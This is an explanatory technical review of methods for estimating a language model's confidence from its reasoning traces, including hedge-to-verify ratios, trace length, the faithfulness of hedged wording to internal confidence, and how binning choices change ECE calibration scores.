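> Each of the nine people shakes eight hands, so maybe it's 72. Perhaps that counts each handshake twice. Let me check with three people: 3 × 2 = 6, but there are only 3 handshakes, so I have to halve the 72, which gives 36. To verify, 8 + 7 + 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 36.

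> Each of the nine people shakes eight hands, so maybe it's 72. Perhaps that counts each handshake twice, but possibly not. I'll go with 72.

Suppose the model states 95% confidence in both traces. The hedges in the first trace are no reason to distrust the answer of 36, because the model tested its doubt on a smaller case and corrected the answer. In the second trace, the model never resolves the same doubt, so 95% is far too high. The traces contain two and three hedges, so counting hedges barely distinguishes them.

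Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, also count words that signal a check. For a trace with $h$ hedges and $v$ checks, their hedge-to-verify ratio is

$$\text{HVR}=\frac{h}{v+1}$$

Adding 1 to the number of checks prevents division by zero. The first trace has two hedges and two checks ("check" and "verify"), so its ratio is 0.67. The second has three hedges and no checks, so its ratio is 3.

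The ratio doesn't measure whether a check resolved the doubt. If the second trace ended with "Let me check. Yes, 72. I can verify that", its ratio would fall from 3 to 1 even though the doubt was still unresolved. Pandey and colleagues acknowledge that empty checking phrases could distort the score but have not tested by how much.

### Finding the words

Models differ in how they phrase doubt, so SELFDOUBT builds separate word lists for each one. Pandey and colleagues first asked four language models, five times each, for 50 words that people use when they are unsure and 50 that they use when testing an answer. They kept the words that appeared in at least three of the five replies from at least three of the models. They then used an embedding model, which represents text as vectors so that similar meanings lie close together, to help pick the ten most typical words of each kind. The hedges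 include "possibly", "maybe" and "seems", and the checks include "recheck" and "prove".

The next step adapts these lists to the model under test. From 90 of its traces, they collected every phrase of one to three words that appeared in at least nine traces. Each phrase $g$ gets the score

$$\Delta(g)=\cos(g,c_{\text{check}})-\cos(g,c_{\text{hedge}})$$

where $c_{\text{check}}$ and $c_{\text{hedge}}$ are the centres of the two starting lists and the cosine measures similarity. Phrases with a clearly positive score join the checks, those with a clearly negative score join the hedges, and the rest drop out.

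The method involves tuning, even though nobody has to mark the 90 answers as right or wrong. Pandey and colleagues set each model's cut-offs by inspecting the scores. They chose ten starting words because that number gave the best average AUROC on the same benchmark runs they report. When they scaled all the cut-offs by factors from 0.5 to 1.5, the AUROC of the ratio alone varied by 0.126.

### Scoring one answer

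The full SELFDOUBT score adds stated confidence $V$ to the ratio. The two are on different scales, so each is first standardised, using its mean $\mu$ and its spread (standard deviation) $\sigma$ for that model:

$$s=-\frac{\text{HVR}-\mu_{\text{HVR}}}{\sigma_{\text{HVR}}}+\frac{V-\mu_V}{\sigma_V}$$

Suppose a trace has 12 hedges and 5 checks, which gives a ratio of 12/(5 + 1) = 2.0. If the model's mean ratio is 1.0 with a spread of 0.5, the first term is −2. The model states 95% confidence, against a mean of 90% and a spread of 5 points, so the second term is +1. The score is the sum of the two terms, −1. The default rule accepts answers that score at least zero, so it defers this one, for example to a person or a stronger model.

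Even a stated confidence of 100% would add only 2 here, so the rule defers every answer with a ratio above 2.0, regardless of stated confidence. In the opposite conflict, the rule ignores low stated confidence because it accepts traces without hedges before computing any score. A trace without hedges followed by a stated confidence of 60% would otherwise score +2 − 6 = −4.

Anyone who implements the method should also check the sign of the mean, because the deployment formula printed in the paper would give −6 instead of −2 for the first term in this example. The difference doesn't change how one model's answers rank, but it makes a threshold of zero far too strict.

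### Results on seven models

Pandey and colleagues tested seven reasoning models on up to 300 questions from each of three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of varied reasoning tasks. Four models provided full traces. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, they had only the summaries that the providers release in place of the trace. These are the mean AUROCs:

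| Score | All 21 runs | Full traces (12 runs) | Summaries (9 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SELFDOUBT (ratio + stated confidence) | 0.7895 | 0.7984 | 0.7777 |
| Trace length + stated confidence | 0.7754 | 0.7659 | 0.7880 |
| Hedge-to-verify ratio | 0.7509 | 0.7674 | 0.7288 |
| Stated confidence | 0.7453 | 0.7475 | 0.7424 |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 0.7407 | 0.7566 | 0.7195 |
| Trace length | 0.6959 | 0.6738 | 0.7255 |

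SELFDOUBT beat stated confidence alone in 16 of the 21 runs, so the trace adds useful information. It beat trace length plus stated confidence in only 12, which is not a statistically significant difference (p = 0.15). This small lead also depends on tuning and would shrink from 0.014 to 0.005 with 16 starting words instead of ten. SELFDOUBT did significantly better on full traces, while length plus stated confidence won six of the nine runs with summaries.

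Giving the ratio and the stated confidence equal weight lowers AUROC when one of them is a poor signal. For Qwen3-4B on MMLU-Pro, the ratio alone had an AUROC of 0.802, and adding a stated confidence with an AUROC of 0.639 lowered it to 0.768.

Pandey and colleagues don't compare the ratio with a plain hedge count, so we can't tell from these results whether the checking words help. There is little other evidence on resolved doubt. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) compared right and wrong traces while controlling for length, model and question. Wrong traces had more hedges per 1,000 characters in one of two sets of tasks, but the density of self-corrections did not differ reliably in either. Grünefeld and colleagues measured uncertainty from token probabilities instead of words and found that it falls more steeply and less evenly in right traces. This is consistent with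 doubts being resolved, but their classifier did almost as well with only the first few hundred tokens (AUROC 0.801), before a long trace would reach its final checks.

### Traces without hedges

Traces without hedges made up 25.4% of the 5,455 cases, and 96.1% of them led to the right answer. Accuracy over all cases was about 80.5%, so about 75% of the answers that followed a hedged trace were still right.

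| Model | Text | Hedge-free | Accuracy when hedge-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Full trace | 31 of 722 | 90.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | Full trace | 77 of 794 | 96.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Full trace | 233 of 771 | 96.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Full trace | 205 of 798 | 96.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Summary | 425 of 797 | 98.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Summary | 406 of 798 | 94.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Summary | 7 of 775 | 57.1% |

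Claude and Grok account for 60% of the hedge-free cases. A summary can leave out hedges that were in the trace, so the result for these models measures the summary's wording. It could change if the provider changed how it writes summaries, even if the model stayed the same.

Gemini had only seven hedge-free summaries, four of them with right answers. The 95% interval runs from 25% to 84%, so we can infer almost nothing about Gemini's accuracy. Pandey and colleagues attribute the low count to sparse summaries, but summaries with few recognisable phrases should be hedge-free more often. An overly broad list of hedges is a likelier cause. Gemini had the loosest of the seven cut-offs for hedges, which could have let in a phrase that appears in nearly every summary.

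The paper also gives a corrected accuracy of 99.4%. A single annotator reviewed the 54 hedge-free answers that the benchmarks had marked wrong, and attributed 30 to grading or the answer key and 16 to ambiguous questions. That left eight real errors, with a mean stated confidence of 98%. The annotator reclassified all three of Gemini's errors as grading problems. Some corrections are clearly right, such as the one for a chemistry question where the model chose "period" and the key had "row number on periodic table". If we count the ambiguous cases as errors, accuracy is 98.3%.

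But the annotator reviewed only the answers marked wrong, so the correction could only raise accuracy. The corrected accuracy also can't be compared with the uncorrected accuracy of other answers. If 2% of a benchmark's answer key is wrong, any group of answers that is nearly always right will have about 2% of its answers wrongly marked as errors, and these may be most of its recorded errors. The measured accuracy of answers with a stated confidence of 99% might rise just as much under the same review.

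Length may also explain part of the 96.1%, because a short trace is less likely to contain a hedge. If a model used two hedges per 1,000 words at random, a 500-word trace would have a 37% chance of containing none, and a 3,000-word trace would have a 0.2% chance. Pandey and colleagues don't compare the hedge-free traces with an equally large group of short ones.

### Trace length as a confidence signal

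Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025), in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, made the main case for using length. They tested four reasoning models built on Qwen2.5-32B, with 1,000 questions from each of ten datasets and three ways of asking for confidence. To combine length with stated confidence, they standardised both and added them, counting shorter traces as more confident. These are the average AUROCs when the models chose a verbal confidence class:

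| Model | Stated confidence | Trace length | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct (ordinary) | 0.679 | 0.573 | 0.673 |
| iw-SFT | 0.710 | 0.756 | 0.771 |
| OpenThinker2 | 0.691 | 0.743 | 0.760 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 0.676 | 0.709 | 0.732 |
| R1-Distill | 0.661 | 0.679 | 0.721 |

For the reasoning models, the sum was the best of the three in 110 of 120 combinations of model, dataset and prompt. Length worked about as well when the prompt didn't ask for confidence. It also separated right from wrong answers among maths problems of the same difficulty level, so it measures more than difficulty.

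Devic and colleagues conclude that length becomes informative only through reasoning training. Althoubi predicted the same in a preregistration but found no such advantage for reasoning models on MATH-500, where the mean AUROC of length was 0.872 for them and 0.878 for ordinary models. Althoubi explains that length is informative wherever a task calls for answers of very different lengths. Devic and colleagues' own results contain a hint of this. When the prompt asked for up to five guesses on TriviaQA, length had an AUROC of 0.759 for Qwen2.5-Instruct, higher than the 0.723 for R1-Distill.

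Length also transfers badly. Althoubi found that its AUROC fell by 0.079 to 0.220 on benchmarks other than the one used to fit it. Lengths from different models need adjustment before pooling because some models write more, as *U-Space* shows for TriviaQA.

Hedge counts and trace length carry much of the same information. Devic and colleagues counted six words in each trace ("maybe", "perhaps", "possibly", "considering", "however" and "or"), and the count predicted errors about as well as length did. This is unsurprising, because a raw count grows with the trace and "or" appears in almost any long text. The hedge-to-verify ratio depends less on length because hedges and checks both become more numerous in longer traces. On full traces, the ratio had an AUROC of 0.767, compared with 0.674 for length.

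### Words that predict errors

In *Lexical Hints of Accuracy in LLM Reasoning Chains*, Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues (2025) measured hedging by the share of sentences with a hedge, which doesn't automatically grow with the trace's length. They tested DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on Omni-MATH, where the models got about 70% of the problems right, and on open-ended HLE questions, where they got about 9% right.

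More hedging correlated weakly with lower accuracy. On Omni-MATH the correlation was −0.24 for R1 and −0.14 for Claude, and on HLE it was −0.10 for R1 and −0.04 for Claude. Trace length predicted errors on Omni-MATH but not on HLE.

Individual words did better. The four most strongly linked to errors were "complexity", "guess", "stuck" and "hard", most of which wouldn't be on a standard list of hedges. No word was reliably linked to correct answers, which fits SELFDOUBT's reliance on the absence of hedges.

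Vanhoyweghen and colleagues also tested a simple rule that marks an answer wrong if its trace contains any of the five words most strongly linked to wrong answers. They scored it with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for chance. The rule scored 0.305 on Omni-MATH and 0.215 on HLE, while a threshold on stated confidence scored 0.065 and 0.085. These figures probably overstate how well the rule works, because the researchers appear to have picked the words using the same traces. Their longer list of 25 words also includes "four", "per" and "positions", which indicate the type of question more than doubt.

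### From hedges to a probability

Neither the hedge-to-verify ratio nor the SELFDOUBT score is a probability. The ratio starts at zero, has no upper limit and rises with doubt. The score can be negative, and −1 doesn't mean the answer is probably wrong. With the default threshold, the rule accepted 70.7% of answers, and 89.7% of those were right. By subtraction, about 58% of the deferred answers were also right. The abstract of a later version of *SELFDOUBT* calls the method a "failure diagnostic", which is a more accurate description than "confidence".

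One way to get a probability is to convert the hedges. Tian and colleagues took the probability for each hedge from a survey or from measured accuracy, and Wang and Zhang describe a third option, in which another model judges the expression in context. "I am not very sure" might become 0.3. Converting hedges suits a single hedge attached to an answer, but a trace may contain dozens, many about ideas the model rejected. In the first handshake trace, a low value for "maybe it's 72" should not lower the confidence in 36.

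The same word can also correspond to very different accuracies. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues report the accuracy of answers whose trace contains "guess", relative to the model's overall accuracy. Multiplying the two gives the approximate accuracy of those answers:

| Model | Benchmark | Overall accuracy | Relative accuracy with "guess" | Accuracy with "guess" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Omni-MATH | 72.5% | 0.42 | 30% |
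| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Omni-MATH | 69.1% | 0.80 | 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | HLE | 8.6% | 0.69 | 6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | HLE | 9.2% | 0.76 | 7% |

No fixed value for "guess" could fit all four rows. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, found a similar problem in short answers from 13 models. They gave each hedge a value based on how consistently a model repeated the claims it attached to that hedge. For GPT-5, the values were off by an average of 0.11 on new questions from the same dataset and 0.26 on other datasets. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) addresses a separate question, whether hedges match a model's internal confidence, and reports that the answer depends heavily on how researchers estimate that confidence.

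The alternative is to recalibrate the whole score on answers that someone has graded. A logistic curve is a common choice:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha+\beta s)}}$$

With invented values of $\alpha=1.4$ and $\beta=0.8$, a score of −1 becomes 65%. On a harder benchmark, the fit might give $\alpha=0$ with the same $\beta$, and −1 would become 31%. The map can shift this much because standardising removes the overall level of doubt. In their main results, Pandey and colleagues standardised the scores using each run's own mean and spread, so the average score is zero whether a model gets 50% or 95% of the questions right.

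As with other trace scores, an ECE is meaningful only after this step, and Pandey and colleagues report none. Their 90 calibration traces are enough to rank answers, but someone would have to grade those traces to fit the map.

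## Whether the wording of a trace matches the model's internal confidence

Hedges help predict wrong answers, but they may not reflect the model's own uncertainty. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues compared how confident each step of a trace sounds with estimates of the model's internal confidence at that step. They call a close match faithful calibration, or faithfulness, which differs from calibration.

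### Faithful and wrong

The idea of comparing a model's wording with its internal confidence comes from Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), who studied short factual answers in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* They define the decisiveness of a claim as the probability a reader would give that it is true, based only on the response. To estimate the model's own confidence in the claim, they sample 20 more answers and take the share that don't contradict it. The wording is faithful if the two numbers match.

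Neither number depends on whether the answer is correct. If a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia in every sample and writes "The capital is Sydney", its wording is perfectly faithful to its internal confidence, even though the answer is wrong. A model that names Canberra every time but writes "It might be Canberra" has the right answer and unfaithful wording.

Faithfulness and calibration can even move in opposite directions. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 ordinary models on ten datasets. GPT-4o mini's wording tended to match its internal confidence more faithfully where that confidence, measured by resampling, had a higher ECE (rank correlation 0.43). For several other models, the correlation was close to zero.

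### Scoring the wording

The main experiments of Gani and colleagues cover QwQ-32B and an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, here called R1-8B. The models answered questions from AIME, HLE, the hard part of SuperGPQA, LegalBench (legal reasoning) and MuSR (puzzles based on short stories). The researchers split each trace into steps at blank lines, and a judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated the decisiveness $D$ of each step from 0 to 1. With $C$ as the estimated internal confidence, the score of step $s_i$ is

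$$F(s_i)=1-|D(s_i)-C(s_i)|$$

A step with a decisiveness of 0.4 and a confidence of 0.9 therefore scores 0.5. The score of a trace is the average score of its steps.

The judge agreed well with people on 300 short answers that each contained a hedge such as "probably" (correlation 0.884). On 759 longer texts the correlation was 0.629, slightly lower than the 0.680 that Liu and colleagues reported for an older judge. Neither set contains steps from reasoning traces, and those steps are often questions or plans. The judge's prompt includes an example in which a pair of questions is rated 0.011. The judge may therefore also give a very low rating to "Does that count each handshake twice?", even though this question is a check and may not express much doubt.

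Yona and colleagues measured decisiveness and confidence for the same claim. Here the judge rates a whole step, which may contain several claims or none.

### Three estimates of internal confidence

The first estimate is the token confidence from *Deep Think with Confidence*, calculated from the probabilities of the five most likely tokens at each position and averaged over the step. Because this score has no upper limit, Gani and colleagues divide it by 8 and cap the result at 1. They chose 8 to fit the range they saw in early tests.

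The resulting numbers lie between 0 and 1, but they aren't probabilities. Suppose the likeliest token has a probability of 99% and the next four share the other 1% equally. The score is

$$\frac{1}{8}\cdot\frac{-\ln 0.99-4\ln 0.0025}{5}\approx 0.60$$

If two tokens have almost 50% probability each and the next three have one in a million each, the score reaches its cap of 1, even though the model is evenly split between two continuations. The lowest possible score is 0.20, when five tokens have 20% each. This scaling does little harm when the score only ranks traces, as Fu and colleagues used it, but it matters a lot when we subtract the score from a decisiveness rating.

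The second estimate uses hidden states, the vectors a model computes internally for each token. It follows a method by Mao and Venkat (2026), in *Recurrent Confidence Chain*:

1. Compare the hidden state of every token in the previous step with those in the current step.
2. Keep only the strong links. With the threshold of 0.5 that Mao and Venkat used, each earlier token can link to at most one token in the current step.
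3. Average the probabilities of the linked tokens to get a local confidence $q_i$.
4. Blend this with the running confidence from earlier steps, $p_i=0.4\,q_i+0.6\,p_{i-1}$.

The hidden states only select which tokens count, so this estimate is a filtered average of token probabilities. It also reacts slowly. If local confidence drops from a steady 0.9 to 0.4, the blended value drops only to 0.70. A step with a decisiveness of 0.4 would then match the local confidence exactly but score only 0.70 for faithfulness. Blending makes more sense for Mao and Venkat's purpose of estimating confidence in the final answer from the whole chain.

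The third estimate uses resampling. Gani and colleagues keep the question and all the steps before $s_i$, then sample ten continuations of up to 200 tokens. A small language model classifies each continuation as consistent or inconsistent with the original step, and the confidence is the share classified as consistent. This measures whether the model would write something similar again from the same point, whereas ordinary agreement compares the final answers of independent traces.

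As with agreement, a high score can come from a repeated mistake. In one MuSR story, somebody moves a logbook to the cockpit dashboard, and the model has to say where another character, Charles, would look for it. QwQ-32B wrongly chose the dashboard after three steps, with a resampling confidence of 1, while R1-8B correctly chose the passenger cabin after 147 steps, with a confidence of 0.535.

Resampling takes a lot of compute, so Gani and colleagues score at most 20 steps per trace. That can still take 40,000 tokens, about twice the maximum length of a trace. To test this limit, they scored up to 100 steps per trace and repeatedly drew 20 of them, which barely changed the dataset averages. But errors in single traces largely cancel out in an average over a thousand traces, so this test doesn't show that 20 steps are enough to score one trace reliably.

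### Different verdicts on the same traces

The three estimates relate differently to the wording, which suggests that they don't all measure one internal confidence. Across whole traces, decisiveness had a rank correlation of 0.631 with the token score and 0.104 with resampling. Across single steps, the correlations were 0.445 for the token score, 0.210 for the hidden-state estimate and 0.163 for resampling.

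The estimates also disagree about which model is more confident. These are the average confidences on AIME:

| Estimate | R1-8B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Token score | 0.909 | 0.795 |
| Hidden states | 0.763 | 0.885 |
| Resampling | 0.734 | 0.787 |

R1-8B is the more confident model by the token score and the less confident one by the other two.

In one LegalBench trace, QwQ-32B writes that it is "uncertain" and changes direction before it reaches the correct answer. The trace's average decisiveness is 0.565. Its faithfulness score is 0.870 when confidence is estimated from the token score, 0.747 from hidden states and 0.615 from resampling, so how faithful the wording appears depends on which estimate we use.

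The token score may match decisiveness best because it partly measures the wording. Mallappa found that token confidence drops at words such as "Wait", to 1.3 standard deviations below the trace's average on MATH-500, and recovers over about 50 tokens. A paragraph with several such words would tend to get a low decisiveness rating and a low token score, however confident the model is in its answer.

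The low correlation for resampling may be partly due to noise. With ten continuations, the score for one step has a standard error of up to 0.16, and the average for a long trace omits most of its steps. Liu and colleagues chose resampling for ordinary models partly because other estimates matched decisiveness poorly in their early tests, but in these reasoning traces, a modified version of resampling matched decisiveness worst.

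### Ordinary and reasoning-tuned versions of the same model

Gani and colleagues also compared two ordinary models with versions that other researchers had fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's maths and science traces.

| Model | Dataset | Decisiveness | Hidden-state confidence | Token score | Median tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary | AIME | 0.793 | 0.882 | 0.775 | 1,300 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning-tuned | AIME | 0.634 | 0.881 | 0.842 | 9,900 |
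| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary | SuperGPQA | 0.804 | 0.841 | 0.739 | 800 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning-tuned | SuperGPQA | 0.463 | 0.888 | 0.787 | 7,300 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | AIME | 0.974 | 0.943 | 0.964 | 900 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reasoning-tuned | AIME | 0.750 | 0.927 | 0.874 | 9,600 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | SuperGPQA | 0.959 | 0.911 | 0.909 | 800 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reasoning-tuned | SuperGPQA | 0.584 | 0.925 | 0.822 | 8,100 |

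The tuned models use much less decisive wording in every comparison. For Llama on SuperGPQA, decisiveness fell from 0.804 to 0.463 while hidden-state confidence rose from 0.841 to 0.888, and the faithfulness score for the dataset fell from 0.821 to 0.529. Gani and colleagues conclude that reasoning training makes a model's wording more cautious without making that caution faithful to the model's uncertainty.

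The wording clearly changed, but the hidden-state estimate can't establish that the tuned model was internally confident in its answers. The estimate measures how predictable the tokens are, and a hedge can be very predictable. After tuning on thousands of traces in which "Wait, let me check" follows an interim answer, a model could give that phrase a high probability, and the step would then score low on decisiveness and high on confidence. The model may have learned to hedge as DeepSeek-R1 does, including when such phrases usually appear.

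The token-score version of this result depends on the divisor of 8. For Llama on SuperGPQA, average decisiveness and the average token score are 0.065 apart before tuning and 0.324 apart afterwards. With a divisor of 10, ignoring any capped values, the average token scores would be 0.591 and 0.630, and the gaps would be 0.213 and 0.167. Llama would then look slightly more faithful after tuning than before. The hidden-state result doesn't depend on the divisor.

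We can't tell which of two models is less confident by comparing how often they hedge, because a model that writes "maybe" twice as often as another may just have been trained on traces that contain more hedging.

### Why hedges can still predict errors

Wording is faithful when its decisiveness matches the model's confidence, but unfaithful wording can still predict errors if the model hedges more in wrong traces than in right ones. Suppose the model's confidence is 0.9 in every trace, and its decisiveness is 0.6 when it is right and 0.3 when it is wrong. The faithfulness scores are poor, at 0.7 and 0.4, yet the wording separates right from wrong answers perfectly. The useful results for the hedge-to-verify ratio are therefore consistent with unfaithful wording.

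Mallappa's data provide some evidence for this kind of relative difference. Wrong traces contained more words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" than right ones, at 6.7 per 1,000 tokens in wrong traces and 5.8 in right ones on MATH-500, and 7.7 and 6.9 on GSM8K. The difference is small, and the dip in confidence at each word had the same shape in right and wrong traces.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, used a measure more clearly about the answer. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations, to predict which option DeepSeek-R1 would finally choose. In 215 of 522 traces on MMLU questions, the probe gave one option a probability of at least 90% from start to finish. In one of these traces, the model goes through all four options three times and writes that it needs to "recall" a term, but the probe's prediction doesn't change.

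But these very confident traces also contained fewer reconsiderations, about 0.015 per step compared with 0.033 in the others. A trace with many reconsiderations is therefore more likely to come from a model that hadn't settled on its answer at the start. The timing of a single reconsideration is less informative. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU, reconsiderations were twice as common after a shift in the probe's prediction, but this didn't hold on GPQA, and for GPT-OSS-120B they tended to come before the shift. Reconsiderations are more useful as evidence about a whole trace than as signs of doubt at particular moments.

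### Prompts that ask for faithful hedging

Prompts can make ordinary models somewhat more faithful. Liu and colleagues found that asking a model to express uncertainty raised their dataset score by up to 0.2. Gani and colleagues tried two prompts on the reasoning models. One asked the model to express its confidence in the trace. The other added a system message that described the model as having "high metacognitive sensitivity" and listed phrases with matching probabilities, such as "highly likely" for 0.87.

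Averaged over the five datasets, neither prompt changed either model's faithfulness by more than 0.006 under any of the three estimates. The longer prompt also hardly changed the wording of the traces. QwQ-32B's average decisiveness went from 0.628 to 0.622. Since the models mostly didn't change how much they hedged, we don't know whether a model that did follow the prompts would hedge in the right places. The prompts may have had little effect partly because the list of phrases was meant for "every answer", while the judge rated only the trace.

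With the longer prompt, R1-8B's accuracy on AIME rose from 62.8% to 77.2%. Many of its AIME traces ended close to the token limit, so the prompt may have helped by making the model finish sooner.

A score for how well wording matches confidence should be compared with the score of a model that always sounds certain. In the older version of the dataset score, from Yona and colleagues, this baseline is 0.5, and *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that current models typically reach 0.5–0.7. Gani and colleagues average only over the range of confidence that a model uses, with equal-mass bins, so the baseline is the midpoint of that range, which is 0.8 if the model's confidence runs from 0.6 to 1. Their main results, between about 0.65 and 0.79, look better than the older ones but don't show that wording follows confidence more closely, because the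 baseline is different.

### Whether any estimate deserves the name

Gani and colleagues suggest that reasoning models may not have a single uncertainty signal that they put into words. But the estimates could also disagree because the first two measure how predictable the text is, while the third measures how reproducible the next step is. A model could be sure of an answer and still have several good ways to continue, or it could follow a predictable routine that often leads to a wrong answer.

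Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, question whether token probabilities or resampling can measure a model's confidence at all. Token probabilities apply to tokens, and it is unclear how to get from them to confidence in a claim. Resampling depends on settings the user chooses, and lowering the temperature makes the samples more alike without changing the model's weights. They suggest sampling at a temperature of 1 with no tokens excluded, whereas Gani and colleagues used 0.8 and excluded the least likely tokens. Even with the settings they suggest, Keeling and Street see no established reason why the spread of answers should reveal a model's degree of belief, and they consider it unproven that language models have degrees of belief.

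None of the three estimates has been shown to measure internal confidence, so it is safer to call them token predictability, filtered token predictability and step stability. Boppana and colleagues' probe comes closer for multiple-choice questions, because it at least concerns the answer. For open questions, a better test would measure wording and confidence on the same claim, as Yona and colleagues did. In the handshake example, the judge would rate how firmly the trace asserts that there are 72 handshakes, and the experimenter would resample from the text before that claim to see how often the model reaches 72 again.

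## How bins and metrics change the verdict

The same confidence values and correctness labels can give different ECEs depending on how we group the answers into bins. The grouping matters a lot for stated confidence because models use so few values. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for a confidence from 0 to 100 on questions from MMLU, GSM8K and TruthfulQA. GPT-5.2 stated 95 for 42% of its answers, and its three most common values covered 85% of them. No model used more than 28 of the 101 available values. The most common values were round numbers such as 90, 95 and 100. Of these, 90 and 95 fall exactly on the edges of commonly used bins.

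### Thirteen response scales

Dai and Wang tested whether a different scale would help. They tried five scales that start at 0, three that end at 100 but start at 20, 40 or 60, and five odd ranges such as 0–73 and 3–38. To compare them, they converted each stated value $c$ on a scale from $l$ to $u$ into $(c-l)/(u-l)$. These are the ECEs for the scales that start at 0, averaged over the three datasets:

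| Scale | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick | Llama 4 Scout | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| 0–10 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| 0–20 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| 0–50 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| 0–100 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.17 |

The 0–20 scale did best for every model. The models adapted poorly to unusual scales. When the scale started at 60, their confidence values still clustered near 100, and the middle 90% of Qwen3-30B's values covered only 3% of the range. On the 3–38 scale, up to 21% of a model's replies were clearly outside the range.

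The lead of the 0–20 scale depends heavily on the bins, however. Dai and Wang recalculated the ECE on MMLU in several ways:

| Model | Scale | 10 equal-width | 15 equal-width | 20 equal-width | 10 equal-mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0–20 | 0.051 | 0.054 | 0.058 | 0.048 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–100 | 0.082 | 0.095 | 0.102 | 0.051 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0–20 | 0.082 | 0.085 | 0.089 | 0.075 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0–100 | 0.115 | 0.132 | 0.145 | 0.078 |

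Dai and Wang write that going from 10 to 20 bins changes the result for GPT-5.2 by up to about 13%, but their published values of 0.082 and 0.102 differ by 24%. The order of the scales is the same for every number of bins, as they stress. With equal-mass bins, however, the lead of the 0–20 scale shrinks from about 0.03 to 0.003 for both models, which is far too small to detect with the 1,000 MMLU questions they used.

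The 0–20 scale also did best when the scales were compared on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. This measure uses a cut-off instead of bins, counting an answer as confident if its converted value is above 0.9 (or 0.95, in a second version). At the 0.9 cut-off, a 9 on the 0–10 scale counts as unconfident because it converts to exactly 0.9, while a 19 on the 0–20 scale counts as confident. Some of the difference between scales could therefore come from where the cut-off falls. AUROC would avoid this problem because it has no cut-off.

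Only the prompts for maths questions included an instruction to work step by step, and the study didn't vary the length of the models' reasoning. A different scale could work best for confidence stated after a long trace.

### One set of answers, two ECEs

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 50 with a confidence of 0.95 and 50 with a confidence of 0.92. It gets 40 of the 0.95 answers right and all of the 0.92 answers right.

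With ten equal-width bins, all 100 answers fall between 0.9 and 1. Their mean confidence is 0.935 and their accuracy is 0.90, so the ECE is 0.035. With forty bins, the two groups fall into different bins, and the ECE is

$$0.5\times|0.80-0.95|+0.5\times|1.00-0.92|=0.115$$

With twenty bins, one edge is exactly at 0.95. If each bin includes its upper edge, the 0.95 answers share a bin with the 0.92 answers and the ECE is 0.035. If each bin includes its lower edge, the two groups are in separate bins and the ECE is 0.115.

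Papers don't always specify which bin a value on an edge belongs to. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) states that each of its ten bins includes its upper edge. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) defines bins that include both edges, so an answer at exactly 0.9 belongs to two bins, and only the code can show which one it was counted in. On a 0–20 scale, every possible value lies on an edge of the twenty-bin grid.

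The ECE differs because the first group is overconfident by 0.15 and the second is underconfident by 0.08. In a shared bin, these errors partly cancel. If $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the signed gaps between confidence and accuracy in two groups with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, then

$$|w_1g_1+w_2g_2|\le w_1|g_1|+w_2|g_2|$$

Splitting a bin can therefore raise the ECE but never lower it. If every group is overconfident, there is no underconfidence to offset the overconfidence, so all the binning rules give the same ECE.

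The Brier score and AUROC don't use bins, so each has a single value. The Brier score is 0.094, slightly worse than the 0.090 the model would get by stating 0.90 every time. The AUROC is only 0.22, because all the wrong answers are in the higher-confidence group. An ECE of 0.035 would make this model look well calibrated, even though its more confident answers are wrong more often.

### Alternatives to equal-width bins

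Equal-mass bins each hold the same number of answers, so none is empty or nearly empty. With two such bins, the example gives an ECE of 0.115. With ten bins of ten answers, the ECE depends on the order of answers that share a confidence. If the ten wrong answers are spread evenly over the five bins at 0.95, the ECE is again 0.115. If they all land in one bin because the data file lists them together, the ECE is 0.155. Stated confidence produces many such ties, so the code should keep tied answers in one bin or shuffle them.

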